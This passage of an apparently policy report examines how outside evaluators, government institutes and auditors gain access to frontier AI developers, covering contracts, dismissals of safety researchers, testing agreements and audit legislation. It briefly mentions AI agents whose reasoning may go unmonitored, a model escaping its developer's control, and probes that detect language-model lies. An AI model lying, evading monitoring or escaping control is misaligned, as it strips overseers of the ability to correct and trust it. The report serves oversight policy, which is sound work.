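The terms of METR's access depend heavily on the developer. At Anthropic, its staff can use internal systems much as employees do and can assess the company's practices in general. At OpenAI, the agreed assessment covers one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had written in October that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

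Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public rules on what an evaluator may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if Apollo can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

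Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the system's logs confirm this, Apollo does not need OpenAI to attest to it. If there are no logs and OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistakes by employees who know only some of the facts, but it also lets the company stop Apollo from reporting facts that only company staff can supply.

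Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In many cases it can also approve or reject individual members of the research teams.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The campaigner Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow, though he considered all four projects reasonable first steps.

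OpenAI described the projects as a first phase and said it planned more embedded work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the projects to the White House Accord, which calls for outside assessment of safety controls but doesn't require employee-level access. By the accord's standard, OpenAI has arguably done what it promised.

### Trade secrets and security

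Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators can see and publish. A person who spends months inside Anthropic could learn training methods that a rival would pay a great deal for, and might later go to work for that rival. Anthropic also says that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors. Developers must also trust an evaluator's security. An August notice in METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents there. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer might reasonably worry that a future attack could.

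According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make leaks less likely. But engineers may be less candid with evaluators when a colleague is in the room, which is one reason to want private interviews, and the ban would make it harder to compare developers. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban can hardly apply to whole organisations, though it could apply to individuals.

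Evaluators accept that some redactions are necessary, as METR did in March. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. How a developer trained a model, for example, may help explain why the model misbehaves. If the developer alone decides which facts are secret, it can remove the evidence for an embarrassing conclusion without appearing to act in bad faith. Anthropic's predefined categories and METR's right to criticise redactions reduce this problem while giving up little secrecy.

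Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason to keep technical details out of a published report, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose which employees an evaluator may question, because the evaluator already has a duty of confidentiality and the developer can check the report before publication.

### What an evaluator could enforce

Neither company's announcement appears to include a clause on termination, renewal or disputes, and OpenAI's 2025 excerpts contain none. The answers to the six questions are therefore incomplete:

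| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right? | METR, if its contract contains the terms that Anthropic announced. | Each evaluator, under its own agreement. |
| What does the developer owe? | Employee-like access for six people, with three exceptions, and no veto over findings. | Access to agreed materials and staff for a particular project. |
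| Can the developer change or end it? | The public terms do not settle this. | The public terms do not settle this. Later phases need further agreement. |
| Who can sue, and where? | METR can. The contract may send disputes to a court or to arbitration. | The evaluator can. The same uncertainty applies. |
| What remedy follows? | Damages would probably be small. An order to restore access is possible but uncertain. | The same, though an evaluator that charges a fee could claim it. |
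| Can the holder afford to use it? | METR has money for lawyers, but needs developers' cooperation for its work. | This varies, but all four would risk later invitations. |

An evaluator's right to publish is more secure than its right of access. If Anthropic objected to a finding, METR could publish it anyway, and Anthropic would have to show that the passage fell into one of the agreed categories. METR would breach its contract if it misjudged the category, but it would not need a court's permission or Anthropic's help to publish. If Anthropic closed METR's accounts, however, METR would have to sue to get them back. It might also lose its working notes, since Anthropic supplies the computers.

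If METR published a damning report in the third month of its arrangement with Anthropic, and Anthropic ended the arrangement a week later, METR would have a larger claim under a fixed term than under a contract that Anthropic could end at short notice. Under California law, every contract includes a duty of good faith, so METR could also argue that Anthropic had acted to punish it. That argument would be weak if the contract expressly let Anthropic leave for any reason. If the term had run out, Anthropic would normally have no duty to renew it.

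Even if a company clearly breached its agreement, damages would do little for METR, which does not take payment for such assessments. METR would need a court order like the one in *Verrall*, but a judge might hesitate to make a company keep letting outsiders into its offices and computer systems after the two sides had fallen out.

METR can afford a lawsuit better than most non-profits because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But only developers can give it access to their unreleased models, and METR says AI companies also provide the tokens, or paid model use, for its evaluations, research and engineering. If it sued Anthropic, other developers might be slower to invite it in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

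Anthropic's and OpenAI's goodwill has served METR well so far, but neither company appears obliged to allow another review. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025, and its access has grown from individual reports to a place in Anthropic's office. OpenAI has also invited METR back since the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power as lopsided, partly because no uniform rules govern the work.

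People who aren't parties to these contracts probably can't enforce them. Without an express contractual right, Hugging Face could not demand that OpenAI give METR more transcripts about the attack on Hugging Face's systems. Members of the public who rely on METR's reports are in much the same position as the residents in *Martinez*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will explain what the documents and data mean. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside evaluator. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

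Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

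Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three fired researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety committee and other oversight groups. They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators, Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

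OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company was finalising its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI did not describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three researchers broke a reasonable rule or lost their jobs for helping METR too much.

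Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious with evaluators. Wang wrote that the message to OpenAI's staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reports that Balesni recalled evaluators still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access in the week he left.

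Korbak could have a claim under SB 53's whistleblower provision if OpenAI dismissed him for warning his managers about monitoring, provided that his warnings met the Act's conditions. The Act probably would not help him if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, because it does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

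## Government testing institutes that test by agreement

Like METR, the best-known government testers have depended on developers' consent, even though governments can pass laws. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, news emerged that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute, which had no legal power to demand access.

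### What the agreements provide

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make chemical weapons, and helps developers fix weak safeguards. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

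CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. It signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports, and added three more companies in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcements describe these terms:

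| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements. |
| Timing | Access before and after public release | The same, with no minimum number of days |
| Scope | Major new models, and joint work on evaluation and reducing risks | National security risks in particular. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. |
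| Confidentiality | No terms announced | Testing can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may join in. |
| Exit | No terms announced | No terms announced |

The 2024 agreements were memorandums of understanding, which usually record what two sides intend without binding them. A court would look at the wording as well as the title, however.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has since stopped publishing research, and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

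President Trump created a second voluntary arrangement with an executive order on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The administration finished the detailed framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither side has to publish results or disclose whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders might never know if a developer skipped the review.

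### Google and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to hold a developer to a promise about outside testing. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had disclosed about outside testing.

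Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by the UK institute and other outside testers. It had earlier defended the delay by pointing out that the March version was experimental.

That reply did not settle whether the institute had tested the model before the public could use it. Google would have a defence either way, because in the Seoul text companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", governments take part. The parliamentarians had a better argument about disclosure, but the pledge set no deadline for it.

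### How the White House interrupted British access

The US government used two methods in 2026 to restrict foreign access to models, the first of which had legal force. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Lutnick relied on export-control law, under which a wilful violation is a crime. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (Mayer Brown, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that curbs on foreign access also shut out safety institutes in allied countries.

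The second method was a request. Politico reported in late September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The date of the request is unclear.

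A senior American official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official gave a policy reason and cited no law. The June order was voluntary, so it could not have created a legal duty, though the request fits the order's idea that the US government should see models before other partners do. After the June directive, both companies knew how quickly the government could turn a request into an order.

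Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. Anthropic launched it on 1 September for a set of US organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to international partners but declined to comment on the reported request.

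OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. ITPro interpreted the request as covering these models too, but neither company confirmed this.

The institute had little to enforce because its arrangements with developers were voluntary, and its 2024 partnership with its American counterpart was another memorandum of understanding. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the two bodies agreed to "share model access", but the White House could still ask developers to wait. British ministers therefore negotiated, raising the matter at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

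The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models. He named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The reports had not listed Google among the companies the White House approached. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes.

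NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He said that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that the institute could test the current generation of models.

Britain could give its institute a legal right to test developers' models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government intended to make the voluntary agreements compulsory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Twenty months later they were still voluntary. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, so a developer that refused would lose access to that market. But the law could not override an American export order. A developer subject to both would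 probably stay out of the British market until Washington lifted the order, since selling there would mean breaking American law.

### Proposals for compulsory American testing

Several American proposals would make testing a legal duty for developers, at least towards the US government, instead of leaving it to their consent. The proposals differ mainly in who would do the testing and whether a bad result could stop a release.

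| Proposal | Who would test | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI | No. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. |
| American AI Security Act (introduced 10 November 2026) | The National Security Agency | Yes, in general. Release would depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. |
| Anthropic's draft bill (November 2026) | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only if the department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a severe and near-term risk. |

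OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, whatever the reason. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that this turns a mandatory evaluation into something close to advice. A developer that disagreed with CAISI could publish the warning and release the model anyway. It would still face public criticism and possible liability, which Khan thinks is workable for most of the framework, but paying damages after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

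The deadline makes the problem worse, because models are most likely to go untested when CAISI is busiest. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models between them. If an agency could test only one model at a time and needed 30 days for each, the other two could have been released untested under a 30-day deadline. This could happen without collusion, since developers often release models close together to keep up with one another.

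Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, allows a 30-day extension. But it too permits release if the government still has not finished, so even the government's power to impose conditions under the bill depends on having enough testers. Without a deadline, though, an agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely and never have to justify a ban.

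Anthropic's bill avoids automatic release by separating the test from the decision to block. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department could then go to court. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, though the department could argue that a similar model might do worse.

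Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws, as would parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before federal testing was ready, laws such as SB 53 could disappear with no working replacement. Democrats won control of Congress in November and will probably press for rules on frontier models, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

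### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can change quickly. NIST says it drafted its 2026 agreements to allow a rapid response to advances in AI, whereas an agency must normally publish a proposal and consider comments before revising a binding rule. Cooperation can also lead to fast repairs. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

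Developers may also be more candid with testers who cannot block their products. They often give CAISI models without the usual safeguards, so its staff can see what a model can do once someone has defeated its protections. CyberScoop reports that government researchers with access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found many previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. If such findings could delay a launch, a company might bring lawyers to every meeting and share only what the law required.

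The drawback is that a developer can stop being candid when it has the most to hide. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a safety regime should not depend on who happens to run a company. A law could require developers to give testers models without safeguards, but getting engineers to volunteer suspicions that testers hadn't thought to ask about would be much harder.

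Some test results are also worth keeping secret. A test may reveal how to break into a widely used system, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that early knowledge of models' hacking abilities could give the US government an advantage worth keeping private. But this doesn't justify making testing optional, because compulsory tests can be confidential too. Knowing that a company had taken part wouldn't help an attacker either.

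CAISI's limited resources may be the best reason to keep testing voluntary for now. A small agency can choose the models that worry it most, but mandatory testing would require it to examine every model the law covered. OpenAI's blueprint would therefore delay mandatory testing until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. An early House draft implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI receives now.

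## Laws on AI auditors and the access an audit needs

Government institutes are too small to test every model, so some legislators want private auditors to do more of the checking. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. A law can regulate who may carry out audits, require developers to undergo them, or give auditors a right to see what they need, and it can do any of these without the others. California's two auditing laws of September 2026 set rules for auditors but do not require developers to hire them or give them access to their systems.

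### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September. AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Checking whether a developer follows its safety framework would probably count as a covered audit, because SB 53 makes following it a legal duty. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would probably count only if the test was part of such a check.

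Registered auditors must follow these rules on independence:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a monitoring system it designed for the company.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
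- People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company until they have finished.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final text lets them start negotiating for one the day after the audit ends. The rule on business ties is stricter and might disqualify Accenture from conducting a covered audit of Anthropic, its business partner.

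AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a report that sets out the results, the evidence for them, any deficiencies and, where appropriate, ways to fix them. The report must also list material gaps in the auditor's access. But the bill does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. If a developer closed an auditor's account on day 10 of a 30-day audit, the auditor would have to record this in the report, but only the developer would have to receive it.

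The public can report misconduct by auditors to the agency, which may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 has no penalty for a developer that obstructs its auditor.

SB 813 creates an optional higher status for auditors. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write the criteria for designation and consider applicants' technical skills, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. BSA, a software trade association, objected that the bill "provides few objective minimum qualifications". The agency must also write procedures for suspending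 or removing an IVO, for example after misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, but not on what it found at particular companies.

### Why a developer might volunteer for an audit

SB 813 states that developers do not need an audit to develop or release a model in California, but it gives them a modest incentive to get one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a completed audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

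An earlier version of the bill offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held certification from an approved private body at the time of the injury, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier.

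According to a law-firm overview published by Mondaq, the meaning of the final wording is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. An audit could also help the person suing. If a registered auditor had described a flaw and how to fix it, and the developer had done nothing, the report would be damaging evidence.

California's SB 1119 does require independent audits in a narrower field, the child safety of companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. The companies covered cannot decline to be audited, whereas developers of frontier models can under SB 813. But a child safety audit is not meant to check for catastrophic risk, and a chatbot could pass one even if the model behind it was good at hacking.

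### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the agency's deadline for publishing the criteria for IVOs from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and its deadline for setting up the registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The order does not change the date when unregistered auditors must stop work, so registration could be optional for 13 months.

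The order also called for advice on stricter rules, such as placing IVOs inside the offices of all large frontier developers, requiring independent verification of the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" that an IVO would test regularly. However, by its own terms, the order creates no rights enforceable against the state "or any other person", so an evaluator could not use it to demand a place in OpenAI's offices.

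The agency's report, written with advice from four outside experts, came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under its recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

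Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes several California proposals that would strengthen outsiders' position. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It would consider having officials assign auditors to companies. It would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could cover some embedded evaluators, whom SB 53 probably leaves out. However, an evaluator that takes no payment might not count as a contractor.

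These are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Requiring audits would also need legislation, and probably a larger supply of qualified auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would make audits compulsory across the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

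The bill would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that the framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, whereas SB 53 prescribes only the topics a framework must cover. The first audit would be due within a year, or 90 days after a developer became subject to the rules, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

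"Very large" developers, those with higher revenue and development spending, would also undergo continuing assessments by licensed IVOs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the yearly auditor would need only basic competence and would check whether a developer followed its framework. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety practices were good enough.

An audit duty has limited value if the developer controls the evidence. The sponsors' June discussion draft would have required developers to give IVOs "sufficient access to company materials", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Auditors would have reported to CAISI, the federal testing centre, so the government would have seen their findings even if the public did not. But "sufficient" is vague, so a developer could argue that a summary of its monitoring was enough when the auditor wanted the logs. An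 auditor with no right to sue would need the government to settle the dispute.

ArcaMax reports that the June draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day. The July bill also has a daily penalty, so a long-running breach could cost a developer far more than under SB 53, which caps the penalty for each violation. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

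According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. That would probably rule out the compulsory audits recommended in California. It would also affect Illinois, where the legislature had passed a requirement for independent audits, SB 315, by early June, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. AB 1405 and SB 813 might survive because their duties fall on auditors and state agencies.

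According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

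### How a compliance review would work

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers three weeks with every new model, to have staff monitor all AI agents during tests, and to "consider" delaying a release if testers find a serious danger. An auditor checking the past year would first establish which version of the framework was in force on each date, because otherwise the developer could break a rule in March, delete it in May and pass its audit in December.

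The auditor would then work out what evidence could prove or disprove each promise. Account records would show how long testers had access. Comparing the monitoring logs with a separate record of every test would show whether any agents had run unobserved. The auditor would need to choose which tests to examine, because the developer could leave out those in which it had broken a promise. Interviews with engineers might reveal tests missing from both the logs and the separate record.

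A developer that promised to "consider" a delay might need only the minutes of a ten-minute meeting to show that it had complied, so a vague framework could pass an audit more easily than an ambitious one. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements and its separate assessments of very large developers would reduce this problem. However, deciding whether safeguards are adequate requires much more judgement than comparing dates, and competent auditors may disagree.

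In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that when the law requires an assessment, organisations tend to do the minimum needed to comply, and assessors may struggle to win support for deeper changes. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Since AB 1405 requires auditors to report only to the company they audit, sharing results would depend on the company's consent or another law.

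### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access (black-box, grey-box and white-box) describe how far a tester can see into a model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, instead proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The two scales are related, but full access to a model for an afternoon would not justify much confidence in how a company had behaved all year.

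In a November experiment, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much deeper access helps auditors (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks trained to answer an audit question about another model. They varied how many of the model's internal layers each probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had, as a measure of computing power.

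For each combination of resources, they recorded the best score that any of their probe designs achieved. They then traced curves connecting combinations with equal scores. If a probe with little access and many queries scored as well as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor could trade one resource for the other. They applied this method to three tasks:

| Audit question | Models audited | What mattered most |
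|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups of people? | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and computing power mattered more than access. |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer opened to the probe was crucial. More data and computing power helped modestly. |

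Deeper access did not always help the probes with kinds of lies that were missing from their training, but more computing power did. So a law that guaranteed full white-box access for every audit would sometimes expose secrets for little benefit. But if the law only let auditors query the model, they might be unable to tell whether the developer had tampered with the answers.

The experiment is more useful to lawmakers for its method than for any specific thresholds. In two of the tasks, the models were small classifiers built for the study, and a real auditor would rarely have as many examples with known answers to train a probe. Better audit methods might also achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to company documents or logs, which matter most in a compliance review, though they say their method could include them.

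They also point out that the investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved. A right to read transcripts would not have solved that problem, and the investigators could not have learned which transcripts were missing by querying the model. An auditor's legal rights should therefore depend on what it has to find out, and should cover queries and computing power as well as access. California's advisers suggested a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service that might help auditors if they could use it.

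### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous of METR described similar "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing in October. Siegel-Singh compares the problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

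SB 813 lets an IVO accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, though the auditor knows the developer can still choose someone else next year. Compulsory audits give the auditor some leverage, because a developer that needs a signed report won't get one if it shuts out the only auditor preparing it. Most of that leverage disappears if the developer can switch to a more lenient auditor.

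Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's advisers suggest considering whether state officials should assign the auditors. This would also stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors with repeat business.

Pollution audits offer some evidence that such changes work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment does not show how much random assignment achieved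 alone. Measuring a chimney's emissions again is also easier than checking an auditor's judgement about an AI model.

If the state assigns auditors, officials could favour those who agree with the government, and an auditor assigned at random might know little about the model. Licensing would help with competence, and clear assignment rules would limit favouritism. The open letter from evaluators in September suggested another safeguard: giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff. A lenient auditor would then risk embarrassment if another found what it had missed.

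### Trade secrets and compulsory access

Developers also object that compulsory access could leak their secrets. Even when auditors can only send queries, that access can be enough to extract training data or train a cheaper copy of a model, as Goyal and colleagues note.

California's new laws deal with this only in part. An IVO can lose its designation for poor cybersecurity. But the final version of AB 1405 dropped an earlier ban on auditors disclosing confidential information, so confidentiality will depend largely on auditors' contracts and on any professional standards the agency adopts. A law that forced developers to admit auditors would need a firmer rule on disclosure, because a developer could no longer protect itself by refusing to sign a contract.

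Auditors can also do much of their work without taking secrets away, by examining sensitive material on the developer's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, and publishing conclusions without the details. For some audit questions, a developer could offer more queries or computing power instead of access to the model's internal layers. But if developers alone decide when this is acceptable, they can use it to avoid the audits that most need deep access. A regulator or court could instead examine the disputed material in private and decide what the auditor needs to see.

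## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

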